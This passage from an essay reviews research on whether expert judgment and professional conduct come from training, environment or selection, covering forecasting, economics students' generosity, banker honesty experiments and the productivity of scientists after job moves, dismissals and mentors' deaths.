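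Forecasts can be checked against events, so they test judges' accuracy in a way that agreement among judges does not. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts by 284 people who commented on politics professionally, including academics, officials and journalists. Scientific American's *Journalist Chris Mooney Is Wrong, Again, about “Experts”* puts the total at 28,000 predictions over two decades, on subjects such as wars, elections and economic collapses.

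The experts in Tetlock's study barely beat random guessing, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary at Econlib (2005). They made predictions both inside and outside their specialities, and Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that knowledge of a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Simple rules that extended the recent past into the future predicted better than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did better still.

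Caplan, a defender of experts, objected at Econlib (2007) that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessing. Tetlock had deliberately avoided "dumb questions", which excluded many of those where knowledge would help most. The study therefore measures how much expertise helps on hard questions about the future, not how much experts know. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that it would be dangerous to ignore experts completely.

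Reasoning style predicted accuracy better than expertise did. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. They were also better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

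Foxes changed their minds more than hedgehogs did when events surprised them. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes moved about 59% as far as the rules of probability required, given what they had said earlier, while hedgehogs moved 19%. If a surprise should have lowered a forecaster's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have moved to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. Tetlock's comparison doesn't show whether people can learn to be foxes. The later tournaments, in which an hour of training improved scores, are better evidence on whether forecasters can learn.

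In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Physicians were much less well calibrated in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. The physicians examined patients with coughs, and their estimates of each patient's chance of having pneumonia were far higher than the share of patients whose chest X-rays showed it. Some of the overestimation may have been caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

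### Regular patterns and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that whether experts develop good intuition depends largely on the feedback they get. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but a physician who sends a patient home may never learn what was wrong. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses, and they had expected to disagree.

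They describe skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind, and the pattern supplies the answer. Two conditions follow:

1. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen, even if the expert can't name them.
2. The expert must have enough practice to learn these signs, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and learned of signs that weren't yet in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition, in Kahneman and Klein's view, because history is too complex to predict far ahead, so practice wouldn't help. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed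 that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

The same person can be expert at one task and poor at another. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors may be good at judging unpaid bills but bad at judging signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Professionals often don't notice where their skill ends, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one.

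Their account fits the forecasters better than it fits the judges. A judge may wait years for an appeal court to review a ruling, if it ever does. But law schools and colleagues teach judges which facts count, which may be enough to keep politics out of their rulings on ambiguous laws. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists court judges among the professionals who perform poorly. That is compatible with Kahan and colleagues' result, since judges may interpret laws impartially but do other parts of the job badly.

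Good professional judgment therefore tends to be specific to tasks that come with feedback or instruction. The government risk analysts tested in 2025 are a partial exception, because they also showed less confirmation bias than students on subjects outside their work. They may have learned a general habit of looking for contrary evidence, but selection could equally explain their advantage.

### Feedback in research work

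Research mixes tasks that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions with tasks that don't.

| Task | What the researcher finds out | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code or checking a calculation | Whether it runs, or whether a second method gives the same answer | Minutes to days |
| Predicting the result of a short experiment | Whether the prediction was right, if the researcher wrote it down | Days to months |
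| Interpreting an ambiguous result | Whether colleagues agree, and perhaps whether others can repeat the finding | Months to years |
| Choosing a research question | How that project went, but not how the alternatives would have gone | Years |
| Judging a theory's long-term importance | Often nothing clear | Decades, if ever |

Shanteau's review listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professionals who show real expertise. But skill at the tasks near the top of the table doesn't necessarily extend to those near the bottom. Researchers often get peer review decisions within months, but these reflect what reviewers like, so they can teach bad habits if reviewers prefer surprising results to sound ones.

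People who know the right rule can still fail to apply it when they get poor feedback. In an early experiment, Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked expert statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various studies would need. The statisticians relied on intuition and made poor choices that broke rules they certainly knew. Ordinary research would seldom have corrected them, because when a small study finds no effect, the researcher can't easily tell whether there was none to find or the study had too few participants.

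Choosing new members is another task with poor feedback, because a department sees how the people it admitted turned out but rarely learns how those it rejected would have done. Shanteau's list of poor performers includes college admissions officers and personnel selectors. In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. A field that selects people by interview and personal impression may therefore be much worse at finding good reasoners than its interviewers believe.

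## Whether economics and banking change their members' conduct

Economists have argued for more than forty years about whether studying economics makes people selfish or attracts people who already are. No field has a longer record of research on separating the effects of training from those of selection. This research concerns generosity rather than reasoning, and a student who keeps all the money in a classroom game may have thought the decision through very well. But researchers have to separate training from selection in either case, so the same study designs can be used to study reasoning.

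### Games and surveys

In 1981, Marwell and Ames gave people tokens to divide between a private account and a public fund. The group did best if everyone put all their tokens into the fund, but each person could do better by keeping tokens and still sharing in what the others gave. Etzioni (2015), in *The Moral Effects of Economic Teaching*, reports that most participants split their tokens about equally between the two, while economics students put 20% into the fund.

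These economics students were already in graduate school, so either of two explanations would fit. One is that a particular type of person chooses economics, which Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi (1993) called the selection hypothesis in *Economics Indoctrination or Selection?* The other is that economics courses teach people to behave in a more calculating way, which they called the indoctrination hypothesis, a loaded term.

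To separate the effect of training from selection, Frey and colleagues surveyed economics students in Zurich and West Berlin in 1987, some on the first day of an introductory course and others after at least two years of training. In one question, a seller at a viewpoint has 100 bottles of water. On a hot day 200 hikers want one, and the seller doubles the price. This seemed fair to 22% of the general public, 57% of the beginners and 43% of the advanced students. Frey and colleagues rejected indoctrination because, if teaching had made students fonder of the price system, the advanced students should have approved more than the beginners.

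However, the beginners and the advanced students were different people with different politics. The published averages were about 51 for the beginners and about 36 for the advanced students, on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 100 (extreme right). Left-wing beginners approved of the price rise less than right-wing beginners did. If the advanced students had been further left from the start, teaching could have raised their approval and still left it below the beginners'.

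The best-known evidence for indoctrination comes from Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993). They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Economics majors betrayed their partners more often than other students did. This difference disappeared when players could talk first and promise to cooperate. According to Etzioni, betrayal became less common among other students as they progressed through college, but not among economics students.

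Frank and his colleagues also asked students, at the start and end of a semester, whether they would report a bill that was too low or return money they had found. By Etzioni's calculation, about 38% of economics students gave a less honest answer about the bill at the end than at the start, compared with 23% of astronomy students. For the found money, the figures were 27% and 10%. The researchers also compared two economics classes, one whose teacher emphasised game theory and the reasons why cooperation fails, and one whose teacher didn't. The two classes gave similar answers at the start, but the first class gave less honest answers than the second at the end.

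Selection into economics can't easily explain a difference between two economics classes, although students may have chosen their teacher. It is less clear that anyone's conduct changed, because the questions were hypothetical and a student who has just spent a semester studying self-interest may only feel freer to admit they would keep the money.

Games have a similar weakness. Frank himself had suggested that economics students might treat an experiment as "an IQ test of sorts" and play the solution they had learned in class. Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) tried to avoid this by leaving envelopes of cash in classrooms. Unlike in the games, economics students did better than other students, returning more of the envelopes, but the researchers couldn't know who had picked up each one.

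### Real donations

The University of Zurich asks all its students each semester whether they want to give about $4 to a fund that lends to needy students and about $3 to a fund for foreign students. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) analysed 96,783 of these decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. New students decide before their first lecture, so any gap between fields at that point can't come from university teaching.

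| Stage | Economics and business students who gave | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 68% | 73% |
| First two years, including the first decision | 67% | 71% |
| Rest of the first degree | 56% | 70% |
| Doctorate | 61% | 61% |

The gap existed at entry, which supports selection. The apparent indoctrination in the third row mostly reflects business students. After about two years, students must pass an exam and then choose between economics and business. From then on, 66% of economics students gave, compared with 54% of business students, although the economics students learned more theory. Before the choice, 73% of the future economics students had given, compared with 61% of the future business students.

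Many students fail the exam, so attrition could also have changed the averages. To rule this out, Frey and Meier compared students only with themselves, using the 7,129 who had changed their decision at least once. Another semester of economics made no significant difference to whether they gave.

This doesn't rule out an effect. If the effect built up evenly, the 95% confidence interval of the published estimate would allow eight semesters of economics to move a student's chance of giving from 50% to anywhere between about 34% and 57%. Still, any decline would not be unique to economics. Veterinary students, who presumably weren't taught that people are selfish, became less willing to give by about as much as business students did after the first two years.

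Economics teaching may also have affected students before university. Students who had specialised in economics at high school were about four percentage points less likely to give. Their classes may have made them less generous, or less generous teenagers may have chosen the subject. Frey and Meier still found the selection result when they looked only at students with no high school economics.

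Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, did a similar study at the University of Washington, where students registering for classes could give $3 to each of two organisations: WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and a group that lobbied for affordable tuition. The data covered 8,743 students, according to *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here* on Bauman's Stand-Up Economist. In a newspaper article that Overcoming Bias quotes, Bauman says that about 5% of economics majors gave to WashPIRG in a given quarter, compared with 8% of other arts and sciences majors. For the tuition group, the figures were 10% and almost 15%.

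The results differed between two kinds of student:

- **Economics majors** gave less than other students, and taking economics classes did not significantly change how much they gave. This is a selection effect.
- **Students with other majors** gave less after they took economics classes. This is a treatment effect.

One possible reason is that economics majors already agreed with much of what the classes taught. If so, a study of a field's own members could find no treatment effect even though the field's teaching would change outsiders.

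Refusing to give to an activist group may reflect a student's politics rather than selfishness. *Alas, Poor Yoram* (The Big Questions, 2011) raised this objection, and Bauman replied that economics students in Zurich also gave less, though the money there went to needy and foreign students. But Frey and Meier's own survey weakens that reply. Economics and business students in Zurich were further to the right and more critical of the funds, and after adjusting for such attitudes and income, they were no less likely than others to say they gave. Both sets of donations therefore show that economics attracts different people, but not necessarily more selfish ones.

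Girardi and three colleagues measured generosity more directly, by having 207 students at the University of Massachusetts play games for real money at the start and end of a semester (described in Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Some were taking intermediate microeconomics, the course that relies most on models of self-interested people, and the others were taking nutrition. The economics students began slightly less generous, slightly further to the right and much more favourable to markets. Over the semester, the two groups changed by similar amounts, except that the economics students may have become less opposed to a statement supporting very restrictive immigration policy.

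This is better evidence than a comparison of beginners with advanced students, but one semester is short, and students in an intermediate course have usually taken an introductory one. If the introductory course had changed them, that change would look like selection in the study.

### Selected preferences and taught beliefs

Studying economics might change what students believe about other people without changing how much they care about them. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2021) tested this in *Economics students* by surveying 600 students at the University of Granada in early 2010. They asked the students whether they worried less about their own money than about other people having less than they did. They also asked whether higher unemployment benefits would make fewer people willing to work, as a simple model of self-interest predicts.

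The table shows the share who scored at least 4 out of 7 for agreement, calculated from the published estimates before adjustment for age, sex and income. Economics here includes business.

| Item | Economics, first year | Others, first year | Economics, later years | Others, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worries more about others having less | 39% | 51% | 43% | 56% |
| Benefits reduce willingness to work | 78% | 74% | 87% | 65% |

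Economics students were less concerned than other students about people with less money from the first year, and the gap was no wider among students in later years. The two groups' views on unemployment benefits were similar in the first year but 22 points apart in later years. Espín and colleagues conclude that economics selects students for their preferences and indoctrinates them in beliefs.

This helps explain some of the earlier disagreement. A decision to donate depends mainly on what a person wants, and the studies of donations mostly found selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, players also have to guess what their partner will do, so a student who has learned to expect selfishness may betray a partner out of caution without having become more selfish. The division could arise because people can choose a subject that suits their values, but they know little about its theories until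 someone teaches them.

But comparing cohorts can't prove that studying economics changed the students, because the later students were different people, and those who found the textbook account of unemployment unconvincing may already have left economics. The first-year gap in concern for others is also uncertain, since it was statistically significant only after the adjustments. The survey also took place some months into the academic year, so the first-year students had already attended lectures.

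It is also unclear which students changed. Agreement about unemployment benefits was nine points higher among later economics students than among first-years, but nine points lower among later students of other subjects. If teaching caused these differences, teaching in other subjects accounts for half of the increase in the gap between the two groups.

Goossens and Méon (2010), in *The impact of studying economics, and other disciplines*, found a similar pattern in Brussels. They asked students how far they agreed, from 1 (total agreement) to 7 (total disagreement), that people exchange something for money because both find it advantageous. In the first two weeks of university, economics students averaged 2.82 and psychology students 3.07, so economics had selected for this belief as well as for preferences. Among final-year students, the averages were 2.62 and 3.60. Psychology students'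 weaker agreement accounted for nearly three quarters of the increase in the gap. The final-year students were again a different cohort, but Goossens and Méon resurveyed the first-year classes at the end of that year. By then the psychology students' average had risen to 3.47, while the economics students' average had not changed significantly.

Espín and colleagues add that agreement about unemployment benefits may reflect support for free markets rather than a belief that people are selfish. Either way, students can learn a belief without learning to reason better. Benefits affect work in more complicated ways than introductory textbooks suggest, so students who all learn the textbook answer could agree and still be wrong.

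Students may also accept a claim because of who made it. Javdani and Chang's *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* reports an experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries. Agreement with economic statements dropped when the researchers replaced a mainstream source with a non-mainstream one or removed the source, so the students weren't judging the statements on the arguments alone. Trusting an established source can be sensible, and the experiment doesn't show whether teaching or selection produced the trust.

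Etzioni concludes in his review that both selection and indoctrination occur. He was already a critic of mainstream economics, and he counts studies for and against without combining their estimates. The evidence for selection is stronger, because several studies found differences at or near entry. The evidence that teaching changes conduct is less consistent and rests mainly on the honesty survey and the donations of Washington students with other majors. Etzioni also suggests that professional economists are more affected than students partly because they join a peer group that shares the same views, but studies of students can't test this.

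### Bankers reminded of their jobs

Experiments on bankers have tried to measure the influence of a professional culture directly. Michel Maréchal told Scientific American (*Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*) that the key question was whether the culture makes bank employees dishonest or dishonest people choose to work in banks. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal avoided the selection problem by comparing bankers only with other bankers from the same institution.

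They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. Some, chosen at random, answered seven questions about their jobs, such as which bank employed them, and the rest answered questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and participants knew beforehand whether heads or tails would win. They got the money only if they reported at least as many wins as a person picked at random from an earlier study.

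Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should report winning about half its tosses. Bankers who had answered the television questions reported winning 51.6%, and those who had answered the job questions reported 58.2%. A group that won half its tosses would reach 58.2% by reporting about 16% of its losses as wins.

The experiment relies on an economic theory of identity, in which a person has several identities, such as parent, citizen and banker, each with its own norms about how to behave. Behaviour shifts towards the norms of whichever identity is most prominent at the time. The same banker might therefore report the tosses honestly after thinking about television and dishonestly after thinking about work, without having learned anything or changed any values. Because assignment was random, a real difference between the two groups would be an environment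 effect. The experiment can't show how dishonest norms became attached to the job.

Cohn and colleagues also tested other explanations. Questions about their jobs didn't significantly change the honesty of 133 employees from other industries, and questions about banking didn't significantly change the honesty of 222 students, which suggests that merely thinking about money wasn't the cause. Bankers who had answered the job questions agreed more strongly that financial success determines social status. Those who agreed more also reported more wins.

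Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, notes that in the supplementary results, employees from other industries reported winning 59.8% of their tosses without any reminder, and students 57.9%. Only the bankers who had thought about television were honest. One could just as well conclude that bankers are more honest than other people until they think about work. Collins believes neither story and suspects that the result was chance. The honest group had only 67 people, so its low score could be partly luck.

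### The replication and the reply

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Bankers in both regions reported somewhat more wins than honest reporting would produce, but the reminder made no significant difference.

The Asia Pacific result is more informative. Bankers there reported about one percentage point more wins after the reminder, compared with 6.6 points in the original study. The margin of error for a sample of that size should be roughly three points either way, so an effect as large as the original one is unlikely in that bank. The Middle Eastern sample was much smaller, and the reminder may not have worked. The researchers tested this by having participants complete word fragments, expecting those who were thinking about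 banking to turn "_ _ o c k" into "stock". Of the 71 who had answered the job questions, 47 wrote "clock" and two wrote "stock". Rahwan and colleagues think the words may simply have been a poor fit for that bank.

Cohn and his colleagues replied that the replication had tested a different kind of bank. According to Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019), they said that their own bank had been involved in several high-profile legal disputes, and that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to join the new study. Rahwan and colleagues had raised the same possibility. They had approached 27 institutions, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that 14 were investment banks. Only two commercial banks agreed to take part, so a study of how a bank's environment affects its employees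 was subject to selection among banks.

Another complaint was that participants who knew about the original study might have behaved differently. About 30% of the Asia Pacific bankers said they were familiar with such research. But the reminder made no significant difference among the rest either, as their average rose only from 5.2 wins to 5.3.

In their 2019 reply, Cohn and his colleagues rightly say that two commercial banks can't show what happens in an investment bank with a record of misconduct. But they also narrow their original claim. They say they never meant to suggest that all banks have a bad culture, although their paper had drawn conclusions about "the prevailing business culture in the banking industry". That leaves one modest result from one unnamed bank. Experiments with brief reminders also have a poor record. Rahwan (2022) notes in *Dishonesty* that they were among the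 first that psychologists questioned when they began to worry about findings that other laboratories couldn't reproduce.

None of this shows that working in a bank leaves people's honesty unchanged. As Collins says, answering a few questions about a job is very different from spending months among colleagues and watching what they do. People also aren't randomly assigned to real workplaces, so a workplace's culture can affect who stays. *Selection effects on dishonest behavior* cites research in which honest people tended to leave groups with unethical leaders while dishonest people stayed, and other research in which financial advisers with a record of misconduct tended to choose deceptive firms. A workplace that tolerates cheating may end up with a larger share of dishonest people without making anyone less honest.

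## What happens to scientists when their department, mentor or colleagues change

Scientists at leading departments publish more than scientists elsewhere. Sociologists have long asked whether these departments make people productive or hire people who already are. The studies below count papers, citations, prizes and jobs, which are at best indirect signs of good reasoning. None of the studies gave scientists reasoning tests.

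The studies are still relevant to reasoning in two ways. If a scientist's output rises soon after they change jobs, the new surroundings are a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in judgment, which would make output a poor measure of how well a department's members reason. If early training changes a scientist's output for decades, the scientist must have taken something from it, possibly better reasoning.

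### Moving to a stronger department

In *Departmental Effects on Scientific Productivity*, Allison and Long (1990) studied 179 job changes by chemists, biologists, physicists and mathematicians. Those who moved to more prestigious departments became substantially more productive. Fixed differences in talent can't explain this, because the study compared scientists with their own earlier records. Luck before the move is also an unlikely explanation, because their output would then have tended to fall afterward.

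Selection could still contribute. In another study of job changes, Allison and Long found that scientists who had published more articles in the previous six years moved to more prestigious departments. A hiring committee may also read unpublished drafts and spot someone whose work is about to become much more successful. In *The Relationships Between Age, Mobility and Scientific Productivity* (1987), van Heeringen and Dijkwel concluded from data on Dutch scientists that changing jobs is a characteristic of productive scientists, not a way to become productive. But they studied moves in general, and a move to a better department may have a different effect.

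In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) asked whether it matters more where computer scientists trained or where they work. They collected the records of 2,453 professors at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates in the subject, and compared two kinds of pair. In the first, both people worked at similarly prestigious departments, but one had trained at a more prestigious place. In the second, both had similar training and records before their first faculty job, but one got a job at a more prestigious department. The table shows how far ahead the person with the more prestigious training or department was after five years in the job.

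| What differed within the pair | Lead in papers | Pairs in which that person published more | Lead in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of training | Not significant | 52.1% | 301 |
| Prestige of job | 5.1 | 57.4% | 344 |

Even in the second row, the person with the better job published no more than the other in over 40% of pairs, so pairs varied a lot around the average.

Way and colleagues also checked whether higher-ranked departments had hired people who were already more productive. For every ten places higher in the ranking, new professors had published only 0.28 more papers in the five years before the job. At that rate, new professors in the top fifth of departments would have arrived with four or five more papers than those in the bottom fifth. The gap over the first five years in the job was 17 papers, so selection on past output would explain about a quarter of it. Selection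 may explain more than that, because doctoral students publish less than professors, so the same difference in ability would produce a smaller gap before the job than after it.

About 72% of the recently hired professors were still at their first department in 2017, and the share was similar at all levels of prestige, so attrition doesn't explain the rest. Pressure to match colleagues doesn't seem to explain it either, since most new professors' output stayed closer to their own earlier level than to what was typical in their department.

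The matching can't account for everything a hiring committee knows, such as what a candidate's referees wrote. Way and colleagues reply that any promise the committee saw should also have shown in the candidate's earlier papers, but a student who has just finished a doctorate may not have had time to publish much. Salaries also provide evidence of selection. Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang conclude in *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* that elite universities pay more because they hire the most valued faculty.

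### Why the result for training is easy to misread

Elite doctoral training could still improve productivity despite the result in the first row of the table. Everyone in the data had already won a faculty job, and this can hide a benefit of training.

Suppose ability follows a bell curve of the same width among graduates of elite programmes and other graduates, but the elite average is 0.5 SD higher. If departments hire only people at least 2 SD above the other graduates' average, 6.7% of elite graduates would be hired, compared with 2.3% of the others. But among those hired, the elite graduates would be ahead by less than 0.1 SD on average, because the others had to be exceptional to get in. Comparing people in similar jobs would therefore miss most of the original difference, whether it came from training or from admissions.

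*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* uses a model of this kind to show that small average differences between graduates can produce very unequal hiring. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* found that 20.4% of universities trained 80% of US faculty with US doctorates. This inequality doesn't show that those universities' graduates reason much better than others.

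### How much of the gap comes from the place

Researchers can also use job changes to estimate how much of the productivity gap between institutions is due to the place and how much to the people. Suppose scientists at one institution each publish ten more papers than scientists at another. If people who move from the weaker institution to the stronger one gain ten papers, the place explains the whole gap, and if they gain nothing, selection explains it. In *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2024) estimate that the institution causes 40 to 50% of the variation between institutions in life scientists' productivity. The rest presumably comes in large part from who works where.

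A strong department provides assistants. In *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022), Zhang, Wapman and colleagues studied 78,802 American faculty in 25 disciplines. They separated the papers professors wrote with members of their own research groups, such as doctoral students, from their other papers.

Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they usually publish with their research groups, compared with 1.05 in the other disciplines. Without the group papers, the averages were almost the same (0.74 and 0.78). In the disciplines with research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had 4.2 times as many funded students and postdoctoral researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Yet members of groups at prestigious institutions published hardly more than group members elsewhere.

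To test whether funded positions lead to larger groups, Zhang and colleagues followed 778 professors who changed institutions in mid-career. They matched professors who moved to places with more funded researchers to professors who moved to places with fewer, by discipline, rank, previous output, previous group size and other factors. Three to four years later, those who had moved to places with more funded researchers had on average 0.9 more group members than the others.

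Zhang and colleagues conclude that extra labour largely explains elite productivity, but their figures allow for other causes. With each step up a ten-step scale of prestige, professors published 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them. About 40% of the increase therefore came from papers that no group member had helped to write. Lighter teaching or abler professors could explain some of it. Chandra and Xu also found that research spending played only a small role, which is some evidence against an explanation based on funded positions, though they studied only the life sciences.

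More recent work also links a group's apparent excellence to where its members work. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) reports that foreign-trained professors in the United States produce 0.09 more papers a year in the most cited 1% than American-trained professors. That lead almost disappears when the study compares only professors at the same institution, in the same broad field and at the same rank in the same year, but their lead in total papers only falls from 1.13 a year to 0.89. The study can't show whether those institutions help people write highly cited papers or hire people who would have written them anywhere.

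### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934, 18.3% of the country's mathematics professors had lost their posts because of it. These professors had produced nearly 47% of the profession's recent output, weighted by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin five of 13, while many departments lost nobody.

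The dismissals were a natural experiment because the government did not choose which professors to dismiss based on how promising their students were. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used them to study 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He compared the change in students' later success at departments that had lost professors with the change over the same years at other departments. He measured a department's quality by how often its professors' work was cited. The table shows the estimated effect of raising that quality by one standard deviation.

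| Student's outcome | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 points |
| Received any citations | 29.9% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

The effects are large, and the group is highly selective, since only about 8% of mathematics students went on to a doctorate. Smaller staff numbers don't seem to be the cause. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger ruled out a rise in students per teacher, and the worst affected students were those whose supervisors had been highly cited. Ten departments lost professors who were less cited than their colleagues, so average quality there rose, which helps to separate the effect of losing good teachers from that of general disruption.

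Selection might still explain some of the effect. Outstanding students often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin for their doctorates, and after 1933 they had less reason to. The later students at these departments may therefore have been weaker from the start. Waldinger got similar results when he excluded Jewish students, who faced persecution themselves, but that check doesn't address transfers by other students.

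The citations cover work published up to 30 years after the doctorate, and many of the students must have worked elsewhere by then. This suggests a treatment effect, but the lasting change may not have been in their reasoning. Eminent professors know who is hiring and write influential letters. A student who loses such a supporter may get a worse first job, and Way and colleagues' results suggest that a worse job would itself reduce later output.

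### Professors who lost their colleagues

In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used the same dismissals to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department reduced their output, even when those colleagues had been among the best in their field.

In a 2009 draft, Waldinger got the same result when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. Disruption and extra teaching should have made losing colleagues look more harmful than it was, so they can't explain why he found no harm. He also found no sign that the affected departments received extra research grants to compensate.

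In the draft, by contrast, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Scientists who hadn't published with the dismissed co-author in the previous four years did not become less productive. Some of the decline may be joint papers that no longer got written, though Waldinger also found evidence of a wider effect. Mathematicians rarely wrote papers together, so he couldn't run the same test on them.

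A summary of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests why doctoral students suffered and professors didn't: young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university. German professors often wrote to colleagues at other universities, so they could get criticism of their ideas from elsewhere. Students had more left to learn and depended much more on one supervisor, who might help choose the problem, teach the methods and read the drafts.

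Other studies find that departmental colleagues do matter. Chandra and Xu attribute 20 to 25% of the effect of institutions to star researchers, which is roughly a tenth of the total variation between institutions. Bosquet and Combes, in *Do Large Departments Make Academics More Productive?*, found that academics benefited most from departments whose members published at similar rates but worked in diverse fields, and less from the presence of stars. These studies relied on statistical adjustments or on people's own decisions to move, whereas the dismissals changed departments for reasons unrelated to the output of those who stayed.

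The benefit may also have changed over time. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2009) estimate that in the 1970s an economist who moved to a top-five university gained the equivalent of 1.68 pages a year in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. According to Waldinger's draft, an earlier version of their paper found that the benefit of good colleagues had disappeared by the 1990s, perhaps because long-distance communication had become cheaper. Waldinger doubts that explanation because he found no benefit in the 1930s, when scientists relied on letters.

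### After the death of a star

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. An unexpected death is unlikely to depend on how a collaborator's career is going, so it separates the star's influence from the tendency of good scientists to work together. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

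Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star's influence spreads mainly among people who work on related ideas, and is less limited by physical or social distance. According to a UC San Diego press release about an earlier version of their paper, which covered 8,220 co-authors, output fell most sharply among those whose work overlapped most with the star's. Waldinger similarly found that professors depended on their co-authors and not on the rest of their department.

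It is less clear whether the collaborators lost ideas and criticism or access to grants and prestige. Waldinger describes a follow-up by Oettl (2008), which found that the loss was large when the dead scientist had been especially helpful to others, as well as when he had been very productive. This suggests that advice was part of what they lost.

A star scientist who helps collaborators can also hold back the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the star's field, while other scientists published much more in it. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader. Able scientists who all learned from the same leader may therefore each be productive but, as a group, be slow to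 notice what the leader got wrong.

### What protégés learn from mentors

Natural experiments like these are rare, so most research on mentors compares students who chose different ones. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, examined tens of thousands of mentors and protégés. They grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations at the time and attracted similar students. Some later won scientific prizes, too late for the prizes to have attracted the students. Ma and colleagues argue that the future prizewinners already had a skill their equally successful peers lacked.

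Protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as matched protégés to win prizes, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become "superstars". These outcomes are rare, so the absolute difference may be small. If 1% of matched protégés won a prize, for example, 2 to 4% of the future prizewinners' protégés would.

Matching on visible records leaves much uncontrolled. A perceptive student may recognise an unusually good mentor before any committee does, and a perceptive mentor may pick better students from applicants with similar grades. A student's discoveries may also help the mentor win the prize, which would reverse cause and effect. Prizes and academy membership depend partly on nominations and votes by established scientists, so a mentor's later fame could help former students who had learned nothing special.

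Uzzi believes that mentors pass on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and told Kellogg Insight that people share it best face to face. Ma and colleagues didn't measure such knowledge, but they found that protégés had their greatest impact when they left their mentor's topics and wrote only a small part of their work with the mentor. If protégés had merely inherited a fashionable subject, one would expect those who stayed with it to have the most impact. The most able students may also be the most independent, though, so the finding doesn't show that a typical student would gain by breaking away.

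The evidence that good supervision early in a career and resources in the current job cause scientific success is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general benefit from having able colleagues nearby. The findings on supervision are somewhat encouraging for mentored programmes, including those in AI safety, but they come from apprenticeships of about three years, and a few weeks of mentoring may have much less effect. Resources can increase output without improving anyone's reasoning, so a rise in publications in a growing field doesn't show that its members are thinking better.

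## Whether scientific norms and rules change how research is done

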